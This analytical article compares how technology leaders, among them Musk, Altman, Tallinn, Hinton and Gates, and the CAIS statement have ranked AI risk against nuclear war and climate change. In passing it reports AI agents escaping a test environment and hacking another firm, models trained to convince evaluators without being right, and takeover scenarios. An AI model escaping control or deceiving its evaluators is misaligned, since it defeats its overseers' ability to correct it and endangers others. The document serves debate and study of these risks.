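# How technology leaders have compared the existential risk from AI with nuclear war and climate change

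## What it means to rank AI against nuclear war and climate change

Since 2014, people who build and sell artificial intelligence have compared its dangers with those of nuclear weapons, nuclear war and climate change. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, posted that year that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He pointed back to that post in September 2026, within days of new warnings from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Such comparisons are often unclear, because "more dangerous" can mean several things and the threat from AI is still mostly a forecast.

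In this debate, a technology leader is the head or founder of a technology company, or a researcher whose standing comes from building AI. Musk, Amodei and Altman run companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are researchers whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord are not technology leaders in this sense, although much of the debate's vocabulary comes from them.

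### The three threats

The United States has used two nuclear weapons in war, against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on how humanity might end, gives a world total of about 12,500 warheads in 2023, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. Russia and the United States hold nearly nine-tenths of them. The gravest worldwide danger would be nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities enters the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so predictions of it rely on computer models, and the modelling teams disagree about how much soot would rise.

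Climate change is already under way and scientists can measure it, but how far the warming will go is uncertain. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, and feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost could add to that. The harm comes over decades through worse droughts, floods, heatwaves and famines, rather than from an enemy attack or any single decision.

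The AI catastrophe that people fear has not happened. They expect it to come from either misuse or loss of control. Misuse is when people use AI to do deliberate harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Loss of control is when AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Misuse on a small scale is already common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks, all far less harmful than a nuclear war would be.

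Loss of control is a less precise term. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events, an AI policy practitioner complains that the phrase remains "poorly defined to date". A chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions technically qualifies. Bengio and colleagues use a much narrower definition, which covers only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition.

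An incident in July 2026 showed the difference between those meanings. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Then about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of another AI firm, Hugging Face. According to ABC News, the testers had deliberately removed safeguards to find the technology's limits. The incident makes the February statement less reassuring, although people lost control of the agents only in the loose sense, since the agents did not remain beyond human control.

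### What people fear from advanced AI

The most extreme scenarios involve superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans at almost all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes an early example of the worry, in which someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The person dies because the machine has a badly chosen goal and enough power to make that mistake fatal, not because it is malicious.

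Alignment aims to prevent that mistake by making AI systems do what people intend. This is difficult even with modest systems, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it fails. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but didn't make them right more often. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues say it is still unknown whether failures like these will become dangerous as systems become more capable.

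In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable. The fear is that if each generation speeds up work on the next, capabilities could advance faster than the checks people have devised, and an alignment flaw that engineers would have caught in a slower process could go uncorrected. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, told ABC News that he gives the scenario some credence but that it is very uncertain whether such self-improvement is feasible.

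### Catastrophe, extinction and existential risk

Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity. About four billion people die, far more than in any event in recorded history, and about four billion survive, roughly the number alive in the mid-1970s. If the survivors rebuild, even over centuries, the war was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, often set at 10%, without ending it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate of an even higher toll, over five billion deaths, from a war between Russia and the United States, though other modellers expect less soot and a milder outcome.

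An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the death of every human. Bostrom defined the broader category by sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called a risk existential if it was global and "terminal" rather than "endurable", which excluded moderate global warming and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Under the definition in a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse must also be global and irreversible to count.

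Critics find this way of sorting risks cold. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that it puts planetary-scale historical violence in a lesser class and by definition excludes genocide from the existential one. Bostrom had written that an endurable risk may still be extremely horrible and is in no way acceptable. That answers the charge of indifference, but it does less to address the worry that money and attention may go to the risks labelled existential.

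The term "existential risk" also has no single meaning. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, includes an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation stays intact but locked into a terrible form. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as printed in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, restricts the term to outcomes that would result in human extinction. This difference matters more for AI than for nuclear war or climate change. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that a permanent loss of control need not kill everyone and could leave humanity alive but marginal indefinitely. That outcome could count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition but not under the American one, so a speaker who calls AI an existential risk may not be predicting any deaths.

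Forecasters need more precise definitions than philosophers do, and those definitions affect which risks count as catastrophes. In a 2022 tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) answered separate questions about catastrophe and extinction. Catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, which also notes that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests might not count as catastrophes, because each killed about 20% of humanity over decades. Similarly, climate change could in principle kill more than 10% of humanity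 over a century without counting as a catastrophe, while a sudden war or an engineered disease with the same death toll would count.

### Five grounds of comparison

Ranking threats requires a criterion. Leaders who compare AI with nuclear war or climate change may be judging how likely each threat is, how severe or urgent it is, how easily people can control it, or how badly they neglect it.

Listeners most often confuse probability with severity. Suppose that, in a world of eight billion people, one threat has a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and another has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Each has an expected death toll of 80 million, which is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths. The first is ten times as likely but a tenth as severe, and only the second is existential. Someone who counts only expected deaths would consider them equally bad. Ord would worry far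 more about the second because he gives great weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. The second threat is a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is far worse than the expected one.

Real assessments also distinguish how likely a threat is from how much harm it would do. In October 2026, a study in the medical journal *The Lancet* placed nuclear war and the malicious use of AI among 17 global threats to human health, according to Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). Although the headlines were about the end of humanity, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that the likelihood of both remains low, while the harm would be apocalyptic. The study pairs nuclear war with the misuse of AI, so it doesn't directly support leaders whose main fear is loss of control.

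Urgency can mean that the harm is near or that little time remains to prevent it. Global warming is urgent in both senses. AI may be urgent only in the second. Bengio and colleagues argue that decisions made today, including what access and permissions people give AI systems, will affect whether future systems pose a risk of loss of control. Nuclear war doesn't fit either sense well, because it could begin at any time or never happen.

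Ease of control is about whether people can prevent a threat, or contain it once it has started. Bostrom noted in 2002 that nuclear weapons are easier to control in one respect, because making them takes rare materials and large plants that are easy to identify. People ordinarily consider a threat worse if it is hard to control, but Bostrom holds that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if human action can change its probability. Both views make sense, because an unstoppable threat is more frightening but there is less point in spending money on it.

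Neglect is a reason to expect that the next hour or dollar spent on a threat will achieve more, but it does not make the threat worse. Bostrom noted in 2002 that existential risks had received little systematic study, and Ord later observed that humanity spends less on preventing existential catastrophe than on ice cream, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Both remarks concern existential risk in general, so neither shows that AI is more neglected than nuclear war.

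Whether AI is more dangerous than climate change depends on how danger is measured. The claim is false if it means that AI is more certain to do grave harm across the world, because climate change is already doing that harm. It is at least arguable if it refers to the worst case. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill judge the direct risk of extinction from warming to be very low, though other researchers reply that the worst climate outcomes remain dangerously unexplored. The claim that AI is the more neglected threat was easier to defend in 2014 than it is now, when more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on a recurring report on AI safety.

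### Three positions

Nuclear war is the usual yardstick for a historical reason. Ord recalls in *The precipice* that twentieth-century debate about existential risk was almost entirely about nuclear war, because that danger dominated. Leaders who compare the two are claiming that AI belongs in a category the public already understands.

Some leaders rank AI above nuclear weapons or climate change, as Musk did in 2014. Others place it alongside them, as the signatories of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement did. CAIS, a research and advocacy group, published the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be given priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A third position is that AI ranks below the other two or cannot be compared with them, because the feared outcome is too speculative or because AI is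 a different sort of thing from a bomb or a warming atmosphere.

Someone can think AI is dangerous and still think it can't be compared with other threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives the example of AI helping to escalate a military crisis. If such a crisis ended in a nuclear exchange, both AI and nuclear war would be responsible for the deaths, and a table ranking the two would have to count those deaths twice or assign them arbitrarily to one side.

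## Leaders who rank AI above nuclear weapons or climate change

Leaders who rank AI first make different claims. Some believe AI could kill everyone and nuclear war probably could not. Others make the more modest claim that AI is arriving sooner than the worst of climate change, or that people at least know what to do about carbon emissions. Several also qualified their statements in ways that change what they were claiming.

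### Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons

In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* quotes the post in full. Musk gave no probability and did not explain how AI might cause a disaster, so readers had to look for his reasons in Bostrom's book. The word "potentially" made his comparison a claim about what AI might become, since no AI system in 2014 could have done damage comparable to that of a nuclear bomb.

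That October he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that, if he had to guess, AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong. The image adds control as a way to compare AI with nuclear weapons. Someone may steal a warhead or launch it by mistake, but unlike the demon, it has no aims of its own.

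Musk made the comparison without his earlier hedges on 11 March 2018 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival and technology conference in Austin, Texas. According to ScienceAlert, he said the danger of AI was "much bigger than the danger of nuclear warheads by a lot" and added, "AI is far more dangerous than nukes."

Musk's ranking compared thousands of existing nuclear warheads with digital superintelligence, which nobody had built and which he saw as the risk to the species. *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'* (Syrmopoulos) quotes him as saying that narrow AI, which does one kind of task, was "not a species-level risk", though he expected it to eliminate jobs and produce better weapons. About a week earlier, he had made the same distinction in a tweet complaining about the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who had dismissed his warnings. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's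 Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat of* (Morris, 2018) reproduces the tweet, in which Musk wrote that general AI has "a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". A utility function is the goal a system tries to maximise, and an open-ended one has no point at which the system has done enough.

Musk's evidence was the speed of progress. According to SecurityBrief Asia's *Musk says AI 'more dangerous than nukes'*, he said that AlphaGo, a Google program that plays the board game Go, went from losing to fairly good players to beating world champions in six to nine months, and that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, then beat it 100 games to nil. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) explains that AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in about 70 hours. But both programs are narrow AI by Musk's own definition. They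 show that a machine can improve very quickly at a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, which leaves open whether a general system would do the same. In the same session, Musk predicted that self-driving cars would handle "all modes of driving" by the end of 2019, and they did not. Still, his extrapolation from Go looks better now than it did then, because general-purpose systems have since improved fast enough to shock Bill Gates.

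Axios' *Elon Musk* reports Musk's argument that a superintelligence could treat humans as humans have treated other primates. Humans became much smarter than other primates and left them small pockets of the Earth, and much smarter machines could do the same to humans. Monkeys are still alive, so taken literally, the analogy predicts that humans would survive but be marginalized, which isn't what most people picture when they hear that AI is worse than a nuclear bomb.

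Musk used the comparison mainly to argue for regulation. He told the SXSW audience that nobody would let people "just build nuclear warheads if they want", and asked of AI, "why do we have no regulatory oversight". MedCity News quotes him as saying he was "not normally an advocate of regulation and oversight", but in this case he wanted a public body to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely. This argument is easier to defend than his ranking, because a technology can need oversight without being more dangerous than a warhead.

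When Musk returned to the subject in September 2026, he pointed to his 2014 post, which included the qualifier "potentially", rather than to his stronger words at SXSW. Denver7 reports that a safety researcher had just resigned with a public warning and that news had come out of AI agents carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Those attacks are good evidence that AI agents can do things their developers never wanted, but not that AI can do more damage than nuclear weapons.

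### Threats that leave survivors

Sam Altman made a fuller argument in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, written before OpenAI existed. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He conceded that other threats, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, were "more certain to happen". But he ranked AI higher because those threats were "unlikely to destroy every human in the universe". He also argued that AI was neglected by comparison, since people already widely feared most of the other big threats.

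Altman did not mention nuclear weapons, but calling AI the "greatest threat" implies that it ranks above them. He was comparing severity, and he conceded that AI was not the most likely danger.

Altman's ranking therefore depends on how much worse extinction is than mass death. Suppose an engineered virus would kill half of humanity and is ten times as likely as a machine that would kill everyone. The machine would kill twice as many people, so the virus has five times the expected death toll. Altman's ranking then holds only if ending humanity is more than ten times as bad as killing half of it. Someone who gives future generations as much weight as Ord does can easily believe that, but Altman didn't argue for it.

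Like Bostrom, he thought a machine might kill everyone without malice, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He wrote that humans wash their hands because bacteria get in the way, without wishing the bacteria any ill. He thought someone would probably give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing at some point. Even if nobody did, survival helps with so many other goals that a program might well adopt it as a step towards them. He also recalled from his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

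Altman's argument is weakest in the step from conflict to extinction. A machine that would be better off without humans would still need a way to get rid of them, and Altman wrote that machines able to build killer robots without human help were probably still somewhat far away. But he argued that, with recursive self-improvement, progress might look slow and then "go vertical", which made it hard to have a strong opinion on whether superhuman AI was ten years away or a hundred.

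He acknowledged that forty years of research had made little progress on learning and creativity, the parts of intelligence that seem really hard. But he argued that these abilities might emerge from a few simple algorithms run with a great deal of computing power, so researchers could be completely off track or "one algorithm away". This is an argument from ignorance, so it allows for such a machine being far off as well as close, as he seems to have recognised. He objected to people who agreed that the machine would be very dangerous but assumed that it would never come, or would certainly come very late.

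Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, judges nuclear war by whether anyone would survive it. In April 2021 he appeared on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an existential risk organisation he co-founded, and said he found it "just really hard to kill everyone by detonating all the nuclear weapons" (transcript, *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, 2021). He saw nuclear winter as the main danger, but thought it very plausible that between a thousand and a few million people would survive even that, and that they would be enough to rebuild civilisation.

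Tallinn deferred to Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, which he remembered as about 1% or less. He still took nuclear war seriously. He was speaking from the city of Tallinn in Estonia, which he expected to be very high on the target lists. The weakest part of his case is the claim about rebuilding. A few million survivors might well manage it, but a thousand, probably scattered and short of food, might not, and the war would then be an existential catastrophe.

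Tallinn thinks nuclear weapons once looked worse on this test. From the mid-1930s to the mid-1940s, he said, nobody knew whether the planet would survive the first nuclear explosion, because the heat might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, calculated that there was a margin of safety. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Tallinn also considers it lucky that physics makes nuclear weapons hard to build and that a single weapon cannot destroy the planet.

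He also expressed a view on which Altman's ranking depends. Recalling a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, he said that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing 100% is not 1%. His host, Lucas Perry, explained that killing the last 1% would also prevent all the life that would have followed.

At SXSW, Musk said he wanted a self-sustaining base on Mars so that "a seed of civilisation" would remain to bring civilisation back after a nuclear war on Earth. Such a refuge helps against a disaster that ends, but it would help much less against a superintelligence that could also reach Mars. Altman's phrase about every human in the universe includes the people on Mars.

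### Threats that people know how to control

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic, compared AI with nuclear weapons on Fox News in September 2026. He had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, so he was an insider but not one of the field's leaders. "We know how to control nuclear weapons," he said, but "we don't yet know how to control AI." He was comparing how well people can control the two technologies, though NDTV (2026) reports this as a claim that superintelligence poses a greater risk than nuclear weapons. When he ranked AI outright, he hedged, calling it "possibly the most dangerous technology that humanity has ever created".

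His reason was the race between companies. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other than on safety. He considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, but he thought the company was stuck in the race because it believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that it therefore had to win. He told Fox News that an AI arms race would be an unprecedented disaster, and he saw no choice but international cooperation.

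Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. He said that the company did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system beyond human capabilities would obey its creators, though he considered the risk from current models low. His statement is better evidence for Coxon's point about AI than Coxon's own slogan, because Hubinger is still responsible for safety at a leading developer. Coxon's point about nuclear weapons is more doubtful. No state has used one in war since 1945, but restraint so far doesn't prove that people have the weapons under control.

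Geoffrey Hinton drew a similar contrast with climate change in May 2023, shortly after he quit Google's parent company, Alphabet, to speak freely about AI. "With climate change, it's very easy to recommend what you should do," he told Reuters (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent' than*): stop burning carbon, and eventually things will be okay. With AI, "it's not at all clear what you should do". Hinton rejected the best-known proposal of the time, a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, as "utterly unrealistic". He wanted people to put a lot of resources into finding out what they could do.

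Hinton is right that the remedy for climate change is much better understood than any remedy for AI risk. But governments have found it very hard to burn less carbon, however easy that is to recommend, so knowing the remedy may not have made people any safer.

Tallinn explained why AI might be harder to control than other dangerous technologies. An engineered pathogen can cause a pandemic, he said, but "it's not going to do a strategy", which leaves humans with some advantage. A sufficiently advanced AI system could plan, including against people trying to stop it.

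People might also lose control gradually. Tallinn describes the adoption of AI as delegation, in which companies and armies hand over decisions that humans are too slow to make. Delegated work does not always turn out as intended, and here the AI keeps getting more competent while its human supervisors do not. This account is more plausible than Musk's demon because it needs no sudden rebellion. A gradual loss of control would also give people more chances to notice and take decisions back.

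### Threats that leave less time

Hinton tentatively ranked AI above climate change on urgency. "I wouldn't like to devalue climate change," he said, calling it "a huge risk too", but he added, "I think this might end up being more urgent." He meant that little time remained for prevention. He considered AI an existential risk that was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now". He did not say that AI was the more severe threat, although the headline of Daniel (2023), *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat than*, described it that way.

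Tallinn also uses timing to separate AI from climate change. His top three existential risks are AI, synthetic biology and "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has thought of yet. *These are the 3 existential threats for humanity* (Protothema, 2021) reports second-hand that he had given CNBC much the same list and had said climate change would not be an existential threat unless some unforeseen scenario came about. On the podcast he took warming more seriously, calling it "very plausibly an existential risk", but probably not within the next 10 or even 50 years, whereas AI could be one within either period.

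He came to think that time is short partly because people who train large AI systems told him they saw no diminishing returns from adding computing power. Diminishing returns, he said, would have been a sign that researchers were still missing something fundamental and had more time. He therefore measures the time humanity has left in computer cycles rather than years, so faster chips use it up sooner. His inference is reasonable, but returns could still diminish later.

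Tallinn has another reason for working on AI first. He calls AI "the only meta technology", because people who get AI right could use it to fix the other dangerous technologies. Preventing an engineered pandemic, by contrast, would leave the whole problem of AI unsolved. This is a reason to work on AI first, but it doesn't make AI more dangerous than anything else. If safe AI would solve the other problems, a company may also conclude that it should build AI faster, which Tallinn would not want.

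Tallinn borrows his method of ranking from the effective altruism movement, which asks whether a problem is important, tractable and neglected. He says AI scores much higher than any other risk. Hinton also puts AI first, but his reason for alarm is that nobody knows what to do about it. If that is true, AI is less tractable than climate change, which should lower its score and make Tallinn somewhat less sure that money spent on AI will achieve more than money spent on other risks.

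Of these leaders, Mo Gawdat warned of the most imminent but least severe harm. Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's division for radical new technologies, said on the podcast *Diary of a CEO* in 2023 that AI was "bigger than climate change, believe it or not", according to Fortune's *The former chief business officer at Google's moonshot division says the need* (2023). He reasoned that "the likelihood of something incredibly disruptive happening within the next two years" that could affect the entire planet was definitely larger with AI.

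In the transcript of Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, Gawdat brought up Skynet, the computer network that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and said "that's not what I fear at all". He thought it could happen but worried much more about dangers three or four years away that fall far short of extinction, such as mass job losses and people using AI to take advantage of one another. He also insisted that nobody could stop the technology, because a company that stopped alone would lose to those that did not.

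Part of his evidence was poor. He put ChatGPT's IQ at 155 and reasoned that a version ten times smarter would have an IQ of 1,600. An IQ score measures a person's standing relative to other people, so multiplying it by ten is meaningless. His two-year forecast period ended in mid-2025 without AI disrupting the entire planet. Climate change caused no sudden planet-wide disruption in that period either, so this outcome counts less against his comparison of the two than against his forecast.

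### How Bill Gates changed his mind

In July 2023 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, cited the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as a reason for hope about AI. He wrote on his blog that the system had its faults, but "it has prevented the all-out nuclear war" that his generation had feared. He also compared AI to cars, which had frightened people too, and which governments had regulated with speed limits, safety standards and licences instead of banning. He concluded that the future of AI was "not as grim as some people think" (Pringle, 2023, *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*). He opposed a pause in AI development because he thought criminals and terrorists would keep working on new tools.

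Here Gates was comparing how people manage dangers, not ranking them. He did not rank them in February 2025 either, when he told an audience in California that young people had four things to worry about: the climate crisis, unchecked AI, nuclear war and the spread of disease. *Bill Gates Says Younger Generations Should Be Worried About 4 'Very Scary'* (Perkel, 2025) reports that he nevertheless expected people to be "so much better off" in future.

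Gates's annual letter of January 2026 contains the first sign of a change. He was still an optimist and gave AI as the reason (Gates, 2026). But he also ranked one use of AI as a greater danger than a natural pandemic, which he had been warning about since 2015. He was worried that a non-government group would use open-source AI tools, which anyone can download and modify, to design a biological weapon (Fortune, 2026).

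By August, Gates was saying that the risks of AI should be "the world's top priority". On August 26 he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words, and he explained his view in a New York Times interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had shocked him. Programming is the subject Gates knows best, and he now thought AI was, in a meaningful sense, better at it than he was. He compared the shock to seeing his first graphical user interface in 1980 and an early demonstration of ChatGPT in 2022. He also complained that the industry had passed milestones it once said would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for biological weapons, and had not slowed down.

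Gates is well placed to judge Claude Code, which is good evidence of how capable AI has become but only indirect evidence about the risk of pandemics or loss of control. On those risks, he relies on other people's findings, like everyone else.

The essay also undercut Gates's 2023 argument. In it, reprinted as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he wrote that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading", because nobody has experience of a technology that can think and move like a human. Yet he proposed an international organisation with elements of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). These positions are compatible because Gates still thinks nuclear controls are worth copying, but no longer takes their success as a sign that AI will turn out well.

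In September Gates used stronger language. At the Telluride Film Festival in Colorado on 5 September he asked, "Is this the greatest problem humanity has ever faced?" and answered, "That is just a fact." He was referring to a broad problem. The Los Angeles Times article *AI anxiety comes to Telluride, with Bill Gates sounding the alarm* lists his five concerns as jobs, biotechnology, cyberattacks, psychosocial harm and whether humans can keep control of AI. Someone could agree that these together are humanity's greatest problem and still believe that nuclear war would kill more people.

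Gates had changed his mind about slowing down too. He said that if someone had a credible plan to slow or pause AI development, "I would likely support that." He compared AI with the arrival of aliens, "a foreign intelligence with a different set of motivations that we can't even understand", and hoped that it would unite the United States and China as an invasion does in films. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, doubts this. He said that China worries mainly about falling further behind the United States, according to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Says 'The Aliens Are Here,' Urges US-China Cooperation To Tackle*.

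Gates came closest to a direct comparison with nuclear weapons on NBC's *Meet the Press*. In excerpts that NBC released on 25 September, he said that AI could drive events that "cause a billion deaths". It was "pretty hard to get to 100%", he said, but "there's never been a weapon as powerful" as ill-intentioned people with the latest AI tools. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, introduces this as a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, but Gates's remark about 100% means nearly the opposite.

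A billion deaths, about an eighth of humanity, would be a global catastrophe, but Gates's remark about 100% suggests he considers extinction much less likely. The figure also fits poorly with his claim about weapons, since the estimated death toll in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review for a war between Russia and the United States is several times as high. Gates may have meant a billion as a minimum, or been thinking about who can use the weapon rather than how many people it would kill.

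His interview on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, supports the second reading. "We crossed the cyber threshold and we crossed the bio threshold early this year," he said in the episode of 29 September. He said that small groups with the latest AI tools could now design a new pathogen, which only states could do before, and that AI models had found security flaws in code that humans had been checking for more than 20 years. Klein asked whether companies' own interests and their liability for damage would keep AI safe. Gates replied that AI was "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near" (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*). He mentioned cars again, along with drugs and aircraft, this time as products whose safety the law doesn't leave to lawsuits alone.

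If Gates is right about small groups, the kind of inspection that made the nuclear precedent hopeful in 2023 would not work for open-source AI. Nuclear inspectors can look for materials and plants, but an open-source model is a file, and Gates told Klein that anyone can take one and switch off its monitoring. He proposed that such models run only on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place.

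### The argument for ranking AI first

None of these speakers makes the whole case alone, but their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. Developers may build a superintelligence, possibly within years or decades.
2. Its goals could conflict with human survival without any malice on its part, because almost any goal can make use of resources that people need.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system obey, or how to stop one that can plan against the attempt.
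4. If control failed, the system could kill everyone, whereas nuclear war and climate change would probably leave enough people to rebuild.
5. Killing everyone is far worse than killing most people, because it also prevents every later generation.
6. People know in outline how to limit the other two threats. They can restrict and inspect nuclear weapons, and they can stop burning carbon.
7. Competition between companies and between countries leaves little time to learn how to control AI.
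8. Safe AI would help with the other threats, but removing the other threats would not make AI safe.
9. Therefore humanity should put AI first, even if nuclear war or severe climate change is more likely than a catastrophe from AI.

Altman's conclusion follows only if a catastrophe from AI is likely enough for the risk of extinction to carry weight. He could concede that other threats were more likely, but not that superhuman AI would never arrive, and he spent much of his post arguing that nobody was justified in assuming it wouldn't.

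Part of the argument does not depend on the claim that AI could kill everyone. If nobody knows how to control AI and competition leaves little time to learn, then work on controlling it is urgent however many people it might kill. Hinton's comparison with climate change relies on little more than that. Altman's ranking does depend on AI being able to kill everyone, because he had already granted that other threats were more certain to happen.

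The number of prominent people who hold this position is weaker evidence for it than it might seem. Musk and Altman both recommended *Superintelligence* when they made their claims, and Tallinn relied on Ord for his view of nuclear war. To that extent, they are repeating the views of a small group of philosophers rather than independently confirming them. Gates is a more independent source because he reached his view by watching a machine outdo him at his own trade.

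But Gates's main argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. He argues that existing AI tools give small groups a power to kill that only states used to have. Many more people could therefore start a catastrophe, and most of them are beyond the reach of treaties between governments. That would be a reason to fear AI more than nuclear weapons even if AI never escaped human control, although the catastrophe would be a billion deaths, not human extinction.

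## Leaders who place AI alongside nuclear war and climate change

Altman, Hinton and Gates have each singled out AI as a greater or more urgent danger than others. All three have also signed a one-sentence statement that puts AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it first. More people can agree to this modest position, including those who think nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe or that nobody can tell which is more likely, as long as they want governments to work on both.

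### The CAIS statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence. It says that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when CAIS released it on 30 May 2023, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no other leader at Meta had either.

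Some signatories know more about nuclear war or climate change than about AI. They include Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University who also models nuclear winter. Their signatures show that some experts on nuclear weapons and climate change take the comparison seriously, but they don't show how many of their colleagues would have refused to sign.

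The climate writer Bill McKibben, whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* was an early alarm about global warming, explained in an email to the Associated Press why he had signed. Given "our failure to heed the early warnings about climate change 35 years ago", he wrote, people would be wise to think carefully about AI "before it's all a done deal". He was comparing how people respond to warnings, and did not say that AI would do as much harm as climate change.

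The statement is about how much priority to give the risk of extinction from AI, not how likely extinction is. A signatory may put the chance at 1% or 50%, and may think nuclear war is more likely. So Altman's signature doesn't mean he had abandoned his 2015 view. ControlAI, a campaign group that collects such remarks, quotes him as answering "Yes" in October 2025 when asked whether superintelligence was still the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Gates was still hopeful about AI when he signed the statement.

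CAIS kept the statement broad on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, and that many people in the field had voiced their concerns only in private. The signatories also didn't have to agree on how AI might kill everyone. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped push for the statement, told the Associated Press that he was not wedded to any particular kind of risk. He added that AI systems don't need to be conscious, or even set their own goals, to threaten humanity. The statement is therefore good evidence that concern was widespread, but it gives little support to any particular scenario.

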